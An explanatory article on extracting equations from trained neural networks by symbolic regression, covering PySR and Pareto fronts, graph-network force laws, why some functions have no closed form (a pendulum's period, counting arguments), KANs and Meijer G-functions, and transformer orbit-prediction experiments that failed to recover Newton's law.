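# Extracting equations from neural networks when the pattern has no simple closed form

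## What equation extraction does and what "no closed form" means

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The function it computes depends on its weights, the thousands or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but reading them reveals very little about that function.

Symbolic distillation, also known as equation extraction, treats a trained network, or one part of it, as an unknown function and searches for a short formula that gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. This search is called symbolic regression, and scientists used it on plain data before anyone used it on networks. Ordinary regression fits the coefficients of a fixed form, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also has to find the form.

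A physicist can differentiate a formula of a dozen symbols, compare it with known laws, or work out what it implies for a very large mass or a very small distance. Equation extraction has done best in physics, where short laws are common. Many functions that people train networks on have no short law, or no known one, and it is less clear what the search returns for them.

### From a trained network to an equation

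*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents the procedure as a software package. The user first chooses a target, which can be a whole network but is more often one component with few inputs and outputs. The software runs sample data through the network and records the target's inputs and outputs. The search then uses only these records, not the network's weights, and fits a separate formula to each output.

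PySR, an open-source program, searches for formulas by imitating natural selection. It stores each formula as an expression tree whose nodes are operations, constants and variables, so x × (y + 2) has five nodes. Several populations of formulas evolve side by side. The program draws a few formulas, usually two, at random from a population and compares them on a mixture of error and size. The better one usually wins. The program then mutates a copy of the winner by changing, adding or removing a node. Sometimes it instead swaps a branch between the copy and the runner-up, which is called crossover. It keeps the result with a probability that depends on how good the result is.

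At the end of each round, PySR may simplify formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and tune their constants numerically. Tuning matters because a formula with the right form but the wrong constants can fit worse than one with the wrong form. Formulas also occasionally migrate between populations.

Equation extraction produces a list of the best formula found at each level of complexity. This list is the Pareto front, the candidates that cannot become more accurate without becoming more complex. A formula's complexity depends on values assigned to its parts, which the user can change. PySR's *Features and Options*, a page of the program's documentation, lists a default complexity of 1 for every operator, constant and variable. Tan and colleagues used a value of 3 for an exponential or a logarithm in their particle experiments.

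Someone still has to pick one formula from the list. The usual rule gives the j-th candidate on the front a score:

score(j) = −log(loss(j) / loss(j−1)) / (complexity(j) − complexity(j−1))

The loss is the formula's error on the recorded outputs, and j−1 is the next simpler candidate. The score is therefore the fall in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. Because of the logarithm, halving a small error raises the score as much as halving a large one. The user can then replace the original component with the chosen formula, which produces a hybrid model, and keep training the rest of the network.

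### Force laws from moving particles

An early success shows how much the choice of component matters. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated groups of four or eight particles under known forces, including spring forces, electric forces and attractions that weaken with distance r as 1/r or 1/r². They trained graph networks to predict each particle's acceleration at a given instant.

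A graph network of this kind contains two smaller networks, an edge model and a node model. The edge model takes the properties of two particles and produces a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that arrive at each particle, and the node model uses the sum and the particle's own properties to produce the acceleration. The training data doesn't include forces, but the network has the same structure as Newtonian mechanics, where each pair of particles has a force, the forces on a particle add up, and the total divided by the mass is the acceleration.

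The 2020 paper argues that the messages should come to represent forces. If we ignore mass and the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, the node model must turn a single message into a single force when there is one neighbour, and the sum of the messages into the sum of the forces when there are many. The node model therefore gives the same result whether it acts on the sum or acts on each message separately and adds the results, which makes it linear in the messages. If a message also has as many components as a force (two in a plane, three in space), the node model is invertible, so every message must be a linear transformation of the true force, such as a rotated or stretched copy.

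The last step of the argument fails when each message has 100 components, and the extraction failed too. On the 1/r² attraction in two dimensions, an unconstrained network with 100 components per message and a narrow one with two had the same test error, 1.6. But when Cranmer and colleagues compared the most active message components with the true force, R² (the share of variation accounted for, where 1 is a perfect fit) was 0.004 for the unconstrained network and 0.993 for the narrow one. Across eight combinations of force and dimension, symbolic regression always recovered the law from the narrow network but never from the unconstrained one. It recovered the law in six of the eight cases from a third network, which kept the 100 components but was trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded ones towards zero.

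An incorrect formula can look plausible. The search returned (0.041 + m₂ × k)/r from an unconstrained network trained on a 1/r force in three dimensions, where m₂ is the mass of the other particle and k is 0.021 or 0.067 depending on which side that particle is on. This formula contains a mass and a distance, but it is not the correct force law.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in two dimensions with four forces, and added a variant that prunes the least active message components during training. This variant recovered the right form for all four forces, with some minor errors, such as a small constant added to a distance or a missing direction. Each search took about ten minutes on one desktop-class chip. The excerpt below comes from the complete Pareto front they published for one message under the 1/r² force. Δx and Δy are the displacements between the two particles, and k and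 c are fitted constants. The scores are calculated from the published losses.

| Complexity | Formula for the message | Loss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | c | 0.0888 | none |
| 10 | k / (r(r + Δx)) + c | 0.0843 | 0.04 |
| 12 | kΔx / r³ + c | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | km₂Δx / r³ + c | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | km₂(Δx + Δy) / r³ + c | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | km₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ + c | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
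| 20 | k(m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ + c | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

An inverse-square force has r³ in the denominator once it is split into x and y components, because each component includes a factor of Δx/r or Δy/r. The formula of complexity 18 is therefore the inverse-square law, expressed along a slanted direction. The next formula adds two nodes and barely improves the fit. The formula of complexity 16 scores much closer to the one of complexity 18 than the word "best" suggests, but PySR's default setting would have excluded it anyway, since it compares scores only among candidates whose loss is within 1.5 times the lowest on the front.

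The winning formula omits the mass of the particle that receives the message. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge model can produce accelerations instead of forces. The receiver's mass then cancels inside the edge model, so the node model doesn't need to divide by it. Both arrangements make identical predictions, so acceleration data can't distinguish between them. The extracted equation describes how this network splits the calculation between its edge and node models, and a physicist has to work out how it relates to Newton's law.

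### Why the network made the search easier

Symbolic regression can also be run directly on data, without a neural network, but when Cranmer and colleagues tried this, the resulting formula fitted badly. They gave the raw data on six particles to Eureqa, an older symbolic regression program, and it returned a formula in which the sideways acceleration of particle 2 depended on the height of particle 4 and the sideways positions of particles 1 and 6.

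Suppose the true relationship is one function applied to a sum of another, and a search must try N candidates to find either one. Searching for both at once means trying every pairing, which is N² candidates. If a network has learned the two functions in separate parts, the search can find them one at a time, which takes 2N. When N is a billion, the example used in the 2020 paper, this reduces the search from a billion billion candidates to two billion. The edge model also takes only two particles as input, however many the system contains, so the formula has fewer variables to choose from.

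This only works if the architecture divides the problem the same way the physical system does. Graph networks suit particles because forces act between pairs and add up. Tan and colleagues warn that a network without such constraints may spread one relationship over several components, so that no single component has a meaningful formula to extract.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is how closely a model matches the data, while fidelity is how closely an extracted equation matches the network it should explain.

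A formula can fit the data well without matching the network, as happened in the cosmological part of the 2020 paper. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network on a simulation of dark matter to predict how dense the surroundings of each clump are, and withheld the densest fifth of the clumps. The network's average error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the withheld clumps. The formula extracted from it had errors of 0.081 and 0.089. Given those errors, the formula's predictions for the withheld clumps must have differed from the network's by at least 0.05 on average. Part of this gap is deliberate, because the researchers refitted the formula's constants to the data and not to the network. Refitting is sensible for learning about dark matter, but it leaves the formula unsuitable for predicting what the network will do on a dense clump. Fidelity to the network would need a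 separate test.

### Closed form depends on the building blocks

A closed form is a finite expression in an agreed set of operations and functions. The usual set contains arithmetic, powers and roots, exponentials, logarithms and the trigonometric functions with their inverses. Mathematicians call a function elementary if it can be written this way, though definitions differ slightly in how they treat roots of polynomials.

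The set of allowed building blocks is a convention. For example, the area under the bell-shaped curve e^(−x²) up to a given point has no elementary formula, a result that rests on Joseph Liouville's work in the 1830s and 1840s. Statisticians need that area so often that they named it the error function, and most scientific software includes it. Anyone who adds the error function to the building blocks can write the area in closed form using that one function.

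The length of a formula is just as much a matter of convention, because it depends on the chosen building blocks. Odrzywołek (2026), in *All elementary functions from a single operator*, showed that one operation, eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y), together with the number 1, can produce everything on a scientific calculator. The exponential of x is eml(x, 1), since ln(1) = 0, while the logarithm of x takes the longer expression eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)). *Evaluating the Exp-Minus-Log Sheffer Operator for Battery Characterization* (2026) reports that the exponential takes 3 symbols in this system and π takes 193, whereas π is a single key on a calculator. A search that penalises length would therefore penalise a formula containing π only slightly with the calculator's building blocks, but would effectively rule out the same function with eml.

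The particle experiments contain a more ordinary example. Tan and colleagues allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, reciprocals, and exponentials and logarithms of a single symbol, but not square roots. Distance is the square root of Δx² + Δy², so the inverse-square law would have had no closed form in that search if they had not also supplied r as an input. They also capped complexity at 25, so the search could not return a formula above that limit. These choices are legitimate. PySR lets users define their own operators for this sort of reason, and choosing good variables is a large part of physics. But when a search finds no formula, that result depends on the building blocks it was given as well as on the function.

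### Four situations that look alike

Even with the building blocks settled, people say "there is no formula" about at least four different situations.

A law can have a short formula even when its solutions don't. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, and so does the acceleration it gives each of three bodies. The positions of the three bodies a year later have, in general, no closed form, so astronomers compute them step by step. Whether there is a short formula to extract therefore depends on what the network learned to predict. The graph networks above predicted acceleration at an instant. If a network had been trained on the same simulations to predict positions hundreds of steps ahead, the physics would have been the same, but the search would have had no short formula to find.

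A function can also lack an elementary formula and still be easy to approximate. Examples include the error function and the period of a pendulum on a wide swing. Weierstrass proved that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as desired. For a smooth function of one variable, the Pareto front typically shows the error falling with each added term but never reaching zero, so the user stops when the error is small enough for the job. The resulting formula can be very useful, but its individual terms mean less than the terms of a law, because a different set of building blocks would have produced different terms with the same error.

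Weierstrass's theorem doesn't limit how long the polynomial has to be, and some functions have no short formula that approximates them well. A function of many variables that all interact is likely to be one of them. For these functions, the error either stays high up to the size limit or falls only when the formula becomes too complicated to read, which leaves the user with something as opaque as the network. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that symbolic regression may not produce an accurate overall formula for very complex components, and that the search grows combinatorially harder with every added input.

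In the remaining situation, a short law exists and the network predicts well, but it did not learn the law. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues (2025) in which transformers (the type of network behind language models) predicted planetary motion accurately. Symbolic regression on the transformers' predictions gave force laws that differed from sample to sample and were not Newton's. An ugly formula may then be the correct answer, because Newton's law, though better physics, would misdescribe the network.

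A long or poorly fitting formula is consistent with all four, and also with a failed search. PySR and similar programs explore a tiny fraction of the possible expressions and are not guaranteed to find the best one. Eureqa had converged when it produced its formula for the six particles, but it had missed a short law.

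## A pendulum's period: a known function with no elementary formula

For a pendulum, we know which of these situations applies. Its period, the time it takes to swing there and back, depends smoothly on how far it swings. Physicists know the exact relationship and know that it has no elementary formula, so we can compare any formula a search returns with the exact period.

Textbooks give the period as T₀ = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. This ignores the size of the swing. *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum* notes that T₀ is too low for every swing, although the difference is almost imperceptible at small angles. The exact period follows from conservation of energy, which fixes the pendulum's speed at each angle. Adding up the time it spends at each angle gives

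T / T₀ = (2/π) K(sin(θ/2))

where θ is the greatest angle from the vertical and K is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind:

K(k) = ∫ dφ / √(1 − k² sin²φ), for φ from 0 to π/2

No finite combination of elementary functions equals K.

### A short formula and its range

For small swings, the exact ratio T/T₀ is very close to 1 + θ²/16, with θ in radians. The table compares the two. Angles above 90° require a rigid rod instead of a string.

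| Greatest angle | Exact ratio | 1 + θ²/16 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 1.0174 | 1.0171 | 0.03% |
| 90° | 1.180 | 1.154 | 2.2% |
| 170° | 2.439 | 1.550 | 36% |

The short formula stays within 1% of the true period up to about 73°. Data limited to swings up to 30° would give little reason to search for a more accurate formula. The short one could easily be mistaken for a law, as nothing in it shows where it stops working.

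The approximation fails near 180° because the period grows without limit there. At 180° the pendulum is balanced upside down, and the closer to that point it is released, the longer it takes to start falling. A polynomial has a finite value at every angle, so no polynomial can follow the period all the way to 180°. The next term of the series, 11θ⁴/3072, only raises the value at 170° from 1.550 to 1.828. More terms would eventually close the gap to the true value at 170°, but any fixed number of them fails somewhere closer to 180°. This is consistent with Weierstrass's theorem, which applies to the range from 0° to 170° but not to a range where the function becomes infinite.

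A logarithmic formula is much more accurate near 180°. The formula (2/π) ln(4/cos(θ/2)) gives 2.436 at 170°, within 0.2% of the true value, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 180°. But at 30° it gives 0.905, which would mean that a 30° swing takes less time than a tiny one.

### Adding the missing function

If the building blocks include K, the exact answer is a single term with seven nodes (counting 2/π as one constant), about as many as 1 + θ²/16. Including K is as legitimate as including sine, since a computer has to calculate both numerically.

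But someone has to know which function to add. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical?* (2026) used a program that tries every formula up to a given size, and notes that such a search is exhaustive only within its chosen building blocks. Its building blocks were a variable, a constant, the four arithmetic operations, powers, reciprocals, exponentials and logarithms. With these, the search could run forever on the pendulum without finding the exact formula.

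Adding every function in the reference books isn't a good solution either, because each new symbol enlarges the search and, as the eml example showed, changes which formulas count as simple.

### A short program instead of a formula

There is also a way to calculate the period without K. Start with the numbers 1 and cos(θ/2). Replace them with their ordinary average and their geometric mean (the square root of their product), and repeat. The two numbers quickly approach a common value, called the arithmetic-geometric mean, and T/T₀ is exactly 1 divided by that value. The mathematics software described in *New features in MathPartner 2021* (2022) can find a pendulum's period this way. For a 90° swing, the steps are:

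| Step | Average | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 0.70710678 |
| 1 | 0.85355339 | 0.84089642 |
| 2 | 0.84722490 | 0.84720127 |
| 3 | 0.84721308 | 0.84721308 |

Dividing 1 by the last value gives 1.18034, which is correct to every digit shown. *Finite Euclidean and Non-Euclidean Geometries* (2019) works through the same sequence scaled up by √2, and its two numbers agree to ten digits after three steps. At 170°, three steps give 2.4390, while the correct value is 2.4394, and a fourth step reduces the error to less than one part in 100 million. The procedure also behaves correctly at 180°, where the starting numbers are 1 and 0. The geometric mean stays at 0 and the average halves at each step, so the calculated period doubles at each step without limit.

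So a function with no elementary formula can still have a very short description. The usual kind of symbolic regression can't return this one because an expression tree can't represent repetition. The tree would have to contain every step in full, roughly doubling in size with each one, because both new numbers depend on both old ones.

The first few steps do make good formulas, though. Stopping after two gives

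T / T₀ ≈ 4 / (1 + √cos(θ/2))²

This formula is elementary and has about ten nodes. Its error is about 0.001% at 90° and 2.3% at 170°, but it fails at 180°, where it gives 4. *The AGM Simple Pendulum* (2012) cites earlier work by Carvalhaes and Suppes on approximations based on the same mean. A search with cosines and square roots could return this formula, but one limited to polynomials could not, so their Pareto fronts for the pendulum would look quite different.

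### Building blocks that cover many functions at once

In *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2019) tried to avoid choosing the functions in advance by building their formulas from Meijer G-functions, which are integrals with adjustable parameters. Some settings of the parameters give x, and others give e^(−x), log(1 + x), a cosine or a Bessel function (a fading wave that often appears in problems with circular symmetry). K is also a special case. Because the parameters vary continuously, the program can adjust them gradually by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, instead of swapping one symbol for another.

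The program samples a trained model's predictions at random inputs and fits a sum of these functions to those predictions. If the result doesn't match a familiar function, the program looks for one at nearby parameter settings. If it finds none, it uses a polynomial instead.

Alaa and van der Schaar tried this on four known functions of one variable, including the Bessel function J₀(10√x) for x between 0 and 1. Their method scored an R² of 0.999 on it, while an ordinary symbolic regression program scored 0.116. When they restricted their method to polynomials, it scored −4.75, far worse than predicting the average everywhere. But the polynomial was only a quadratic, which can cross zero at most twice, and this curve crosses zero three times. A polynomial of higher degree would have fitted well. The test therefore shows how much shorter a formula can be with the right building block, not that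 polynomials can't fit the curve.

The winning formula, a modified Bessel function of order 0.0003 applied to an imaginary number, also takes some work to recognise. A mathematician can see that this is J₀ with a small numerical error, but a doctor reading a risk equation probably couldn't. For sin(x), the method returned a power of x, with a reported R² of 0.999 between 0 and 1. That range is too short to show that the function is a wave, just as swings up to 30° don't show that a pendulum's period diverges.

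Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, object that a Meijer G-function has no familiar closed form for almost all parameter values, so training is very unlikely to produce one that people can read. They also point out that the 2019 method can't represent the product of three inputs, x₁x₂x₃. In practice, that method only added up functions of single inputs and of products of two inputs. They instead used a search to decide how to combine functions from five simple families, including cubic polynomials, exponentials and sine waves.

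Crabbe, Zame and colleagues (2020), in *Learning outside the Black-Box*, kept the Meijer G-functions but found five configurations that cover most familiar functions, including several Bessel functions. One to five terms were enough to approximate the models they had trained on real datasets. Using the five configurations reduces the search considerably, but the objection about readability still applies.

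### Networks made of curves

With a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), researchers can wait until after training to choose the functions. Each connection has its own adjustable curve, usually a spline (short pieces of polynomial joined smoothly), and each node adds up its inputs. *KAN* (2024), which introduced these networks, argues that symbolic regression can't learn a special function such as a Bessel function unless someone supplies it, but that splines can still approximate it.

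That paper tested KANs on 15 special functions of two variables, including the incomplete elliptic integral of the first kind, which has the pendulum's K as a special case. On that integral, the best KAN had a typical error of 0.00012, compared with 0.00055 for an ordinary network, and it needed only eight curves. The result is still not an equation, and the paper compares it to breaking one large lookup table into several one-dimensional ones. A person can plot and inspect each curve, which is useful, but can't differentiate the result by hand or work out what it implies outside the range of the splines.

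The advantage in accuracy depends on how one compares the networks. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) retested eight of these functions. With equal numbers of parameters, KANs did better than ordinary networks on seven. With equal amounts of computation, they did better on two, worse on one and about the same on the other five. When the ordinary networks also used spline curves, they matched or beat the KANs on every function. The benefit came from the splines, so accuracy again depended on the networks' building blocks.

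Someone who wants a formula still has to replace each curve with a symbolic function. The standard method fits every function in a library to each curve separately and keeps the best match. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, found that several functions often fit a curve about equally well, so a different random starting point or network width can produce a different formula from the same data. They instead try each candidate inside the whole network, retrain briefly and keep the one that gives the lowest overall error. They compared several versions of both methods on ten physics formulas, and theirs had the lowest median error on seven. In the most extreme case, the median error fell from 9.49 to 0.02.

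Sometimes the curves don't resemble any short formula, even when the complete function has one. Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a KAN on sin(x)/x. It predicted accurately, but none of its active curves was close to a short expression. When they let the network use symbolic functions alongside splines during training and penalized the number of terms, all of its active curves were. On real measurements of concrete strength, a single simple function could match none of the curves to within 1% before this change and 78% of them after it, while R² fell from 0.915 to 0.894.

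KANs do recover correct formulas in favourable conditions. *Deep Legendre Transform* (2025) reports that they succeeded in three out of three cases on functions of two variables, with constants correct up to rounding. Each case had a closed form that the library of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms could express.

### Why most functions have no short formula

The pendulum's period is unusual in having a short description. A counting argument shows that most functions have none, whatever building blocks are used.

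A formula can be written as a string of k symbols chosen from V possible ones. There are at most V^k such strings, so choosing one conveys at most k × log₂(V) bits of information. A formula of 25 symbols chosen from ten possible ones therefore conveys at most about 83 bits. The digits of any constants add more bits, possibly many more. For example, *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) describes a formula with only three constants that can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as desired.

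If all we know about a function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, is that its slope never exceeds some limit, then identifying it to within an error of about ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d bits. Dividing each input's range into steps of size ε makes (1/ε)^d cells. In each cell, the function can bulge up or down by roughly ε without breaking the slope limit, whatever it does in the other cells, so recording the directions takes one bit per cell.

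For an error of 0.01 and one input, that is about 100 bits, or 30 symbols from a set of ten. For five inputs, it is about 10 billion bits, or three billion symbols. These figures leave out constant factors, but no plausible factor would make the five-input formula readable.

Adding building blocks barely helps. Doubling the set from ten symbols to twenty lets each symbol carry one more bit, which shortens the formula from 3 billion symbols to about 2.3 billion. The same limit applies to short programs, because there are only 2^m programs of m bits. Ten billion bits would fit in 625 million weights of 16 bits each, so a neural network of ordinary size could hold a function that no readable formula can express.

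Smoother functions need fewer bits. Mao and Xu give the general requirement for d inputs as (1/ε)^(d/r) bits, where r is the number of bounded derivatives. The slope limit above corresponds to r = 1. With five inputs, raising r from 1 to 5 reduces the exponent from 5 to 1, but the factors omitted from this formula can grow with the number of inputs. *Approximation of Functions* (2026) reports that even for some classes of infinitely smooth functions, the resources needed to approximate them closely everywhere grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

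The number of possible formulas also helps to explain why searches miss formulas that exist. The longest formula in AI Feynman, a standard set of test problems from physics, has 40 nodes. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) calculates that even if the shape of that formula's tree is known, there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in the symbols. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, puts the practical limit of exhaustive search at about ten nodes. Programs that sample the possibilities can search longer formulas, but they can also miss short ones. Desmond describes a test on 100,000 noiseless points from the bell curve, which has a seven-node formula. The exhaustive search found that formula, one other program found a longer version of it, and the remaining four, including PySR, returned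 only approximations.

### Real patterns are not arbitrary

In practice, nobody trains a network on an arbitrary function. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) makes the same point about numerical methods in general, saying that whether a problem with many inputs is manageable depends on the class of functions involved. One test function in *KAN* has 100 inputs but fits on one line, because it is the exponential of the average of sin²(πx/2) over all of them. Every input enters in the same way, and the inputs combine only through a sum, much as the forces between particles do.

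Physics offers some support for expecting short formulas. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) applied exhaustive search to a problem in cosmology and could only cover expressions of up to eight or nine nodes. It suggests that this limit may not be a serious concern, because expressions from a wide range of physical problems are typically about that short.

That seems right for much of physics, but the sample is biased, since textbooks mostly contain relationships that somebody managed to write down. The reply gives much less reason to expect a short formula for a patient's risk of dying or the next word in a sentence. It also addresses only the pattern, and the network may not have learned the short law even where one exists.

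## Planetary orbits: a simple law that the network did not learn in that form

In the orbit experiment mentioned earlier, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) failed to extract Newton's law of gravitation from an accurate network. The law should be an easy target for equation extraction because it is short, a computer can generate unlimited examples, and physicists already know the right answer. Later studies disagree about why the extraction failed.

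The experiment is modelled on the history of astronomy. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict the planets' positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, and could apply the same force to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts as well as Kepler's ellipses also contains something like Newton's force.

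### Predicting positions

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star of 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass and up to ten much lighter planets. They left out the planets' weak pull on each other, so every planet followed an ellipse. They recorded the positions every week or every six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which turned each orbit into a sequence of symbols (tokens), like a text. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights on a dataset of 20 billion tokens to predict the next position from the earlier ones.

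The network's R² was above 0.9999 on solar systems outside the training data. Even when predicting 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming the planet had not moved.

A search for a formula behind these positions would have had little chance, whatever the network had learned. An ellipse has a short equation, but finding where a planet is on its ellipse at a given time means solving Kepler's equation:

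M = E − e sin(E)

Here e measures how elongated the ellipse is, M is an angle that grows steadily with time, and E is an angle that gives the planet's position on the ellipse. No elementary formula gives E in terms of M and e, so computers find it numerically. But the force has a short formula, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues therefore needed the network to output forces.

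They began with a more general test called an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise from a few examples in one way rather than another. They made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of a planet's true state, meaning the masses, relative position and relative velocity. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' outputs for new orbits. If the network organised orbits by their state, the copies should have given similar outputs for orbits in similar states. Often they didn't, and they often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states.

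### Five formulas for one force

To get forces out of the network, the researchers fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a new task. They first gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each, and tested it on 1,000 more. They made this test easier by revealing the force at two moments of each test orbit and keeping only the 5,000 test points that most resembled the training points.

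PySR then searched for a formula that matched the network's predicted forces. Its inputs were the true masses and distance, although the network had received only positions. Formulas could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials, with up to 20 nodes. Newton's law needs ten, including its constant. The researchers ran the search on five random sets of 1,000 test points, which the paper calls galaxies. The table leaves out constant factors.

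| Sample | Formula for the force | Missing quantities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² | none |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | m₁ |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | m₂ and r |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₂ and r |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₂ |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | m₁ and r |

None of these formulas is close to Newton's law. Three of them don't contain the distance, so they give a planet the same force all the way round its orbit. The formula from sample 4 is negative at some distances, but the strength of a force can't be negative. In the formula from sample 1, dividing by 1/r + m₂ makes the force grow with distance and shrink with mass, the reverse of gravity.

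One of the five formulas gives practically the same force for every planet at every distance. The planets in the training data have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, and for values of m that small, cos(cos(2.19m)) and cos(cos(e^m)) both vary by less than 0.1%. The nearly constant formula is the one from either sample 2 or sample 5, depending on which of m₁ and m₂ is the planet's mass.

As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the network with a simple predictor that received the true state. For each test point, it found the two training points with the most similar states and used their forces. The same search returned Newton's law for all five samples when run on this predictor's outputs. The search's building blocks, size limit and number of points were therefore good enough to find the law from nearly correct forces.

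### What the five formulas are evidence for

All five samples came at random from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network with fixed weights made all the predictions, so the function it computes didn't change between samples. The paper therefore goes too far when it interprets the table as a sign that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas differ because of the search. When no short formula fits well, many fit about equally badly, and a slightly different set of points can change which one the search selects. The table doesn't list the formulas' errors, so readers can't tell how bad the fits were.

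With the control, the experiment shows that the fine-tuned network's forces don't follow Newton's law. It doesn't show what the network computes instead, so we can't treat cos(cos(2.19m₁)) as a description of its method.

The control's task was also easier than the network's, because the control received the masses. An orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, because that mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration. The network's only information about the planet's mass in a test orbit was the force at the two revealed moments, so it would have had to store a separate scale for each of 1,000 orbits.

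This can't be the whole explanation. A network that followed Newton's law but had to guess the planet's mass could still have produced forces roughly proportional to the star's mass divided by r², and the search could have returned that formula. Vafa and colleagues also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion around their shared centre reveals both masses. This time the search returned m₁e^(−r), which at least decreases with distance but is still wrong.

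The wide range of forces may also have made the network's predictions worse. In the simulated systems, planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000, stars' masses by a factor of ten and the squared size of the orbits by a factor of nearly 20,000, so the strongest forces are about two billion times the weakest. The researchers chose the best version of the fine-tuned network by its squared error, which gives almost no weight to weak forces, and the predictions for many planets could be poor for that reason alone. The control wasn't affected because it copied forces from similar cases.

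### Whether fine-tuning damaged the network

The results so far come from the fine-tuned network. The original network, which predicted positions, might have represented forces before fine-tuning destroyed that representation. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this is what happened.

They used a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum matches a known quantity, here the force, without changing the network. If the probe also works on new data, the activations must contain the quantity in an accessible form. The table compares this probe with other methods on 50 sets of orbits from outside the range of the training data.

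| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Internò and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the probe's output and got a 1/r² term plus a leftover expression in the distance and the star's mass. For the fully fine-tuned network, they report essentially the formula from sample 1. They also found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance, but not of mass.

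These results make the five formulas weaker evidence about the original network, but they don't establish that it contained Newton's law. An average error of 25% is large for a law that is exact in the simulation. The formula also adds 1/r² to another term, while Newton's law multiplies it by both masses. And because the researchers fitted the probe to true Newtonian forces, some of the 1/r² may come from the fitting. The poor result for raw positions rules out the simplest version of this objection. But a large network computes thousands of nonlinear functions of its inputs, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate many quantities that the network doesn't use.

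Internò and colleagues' explanation for the damage is also incomplete. They blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That fits the experiment on our own solar system, which has only one star. But the five formulas came from a network fine-tuned on 9,000 systems, whose stars varied tenfold in mass.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have already learned something it had not. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a supernova simulation badly. A linear probe for the gas's internal energy had an average error of 140%, but full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%. The fine-tuned network had learned about energy during the test. An equation extracted after fine-tuning may therefore describe something the original network never computed.

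### Ellipses with a long memory, forces with a short one

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network didn't learn Newton's law and look for the cause in how it was built. They start with the 7,000 bins, each of which the network represents by 768 numbers. These numbers are random before training, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

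In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear readout of a bin's true coordinate had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't reliably calculate a distance from such a poor map, let alone an inverse-square force. They acknowledge that a better map might exist in a nonlinear form. One probably does, at least in part, since the network couldn't have predicted positions so accurately if it failed to distinguish neighbouring regions of space.

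Learning a good map takes more data when there are more bins. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error (1 − R²) was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this with worse results, apparently because small errors build up when a network repeatedly predicts from its own predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions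 than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

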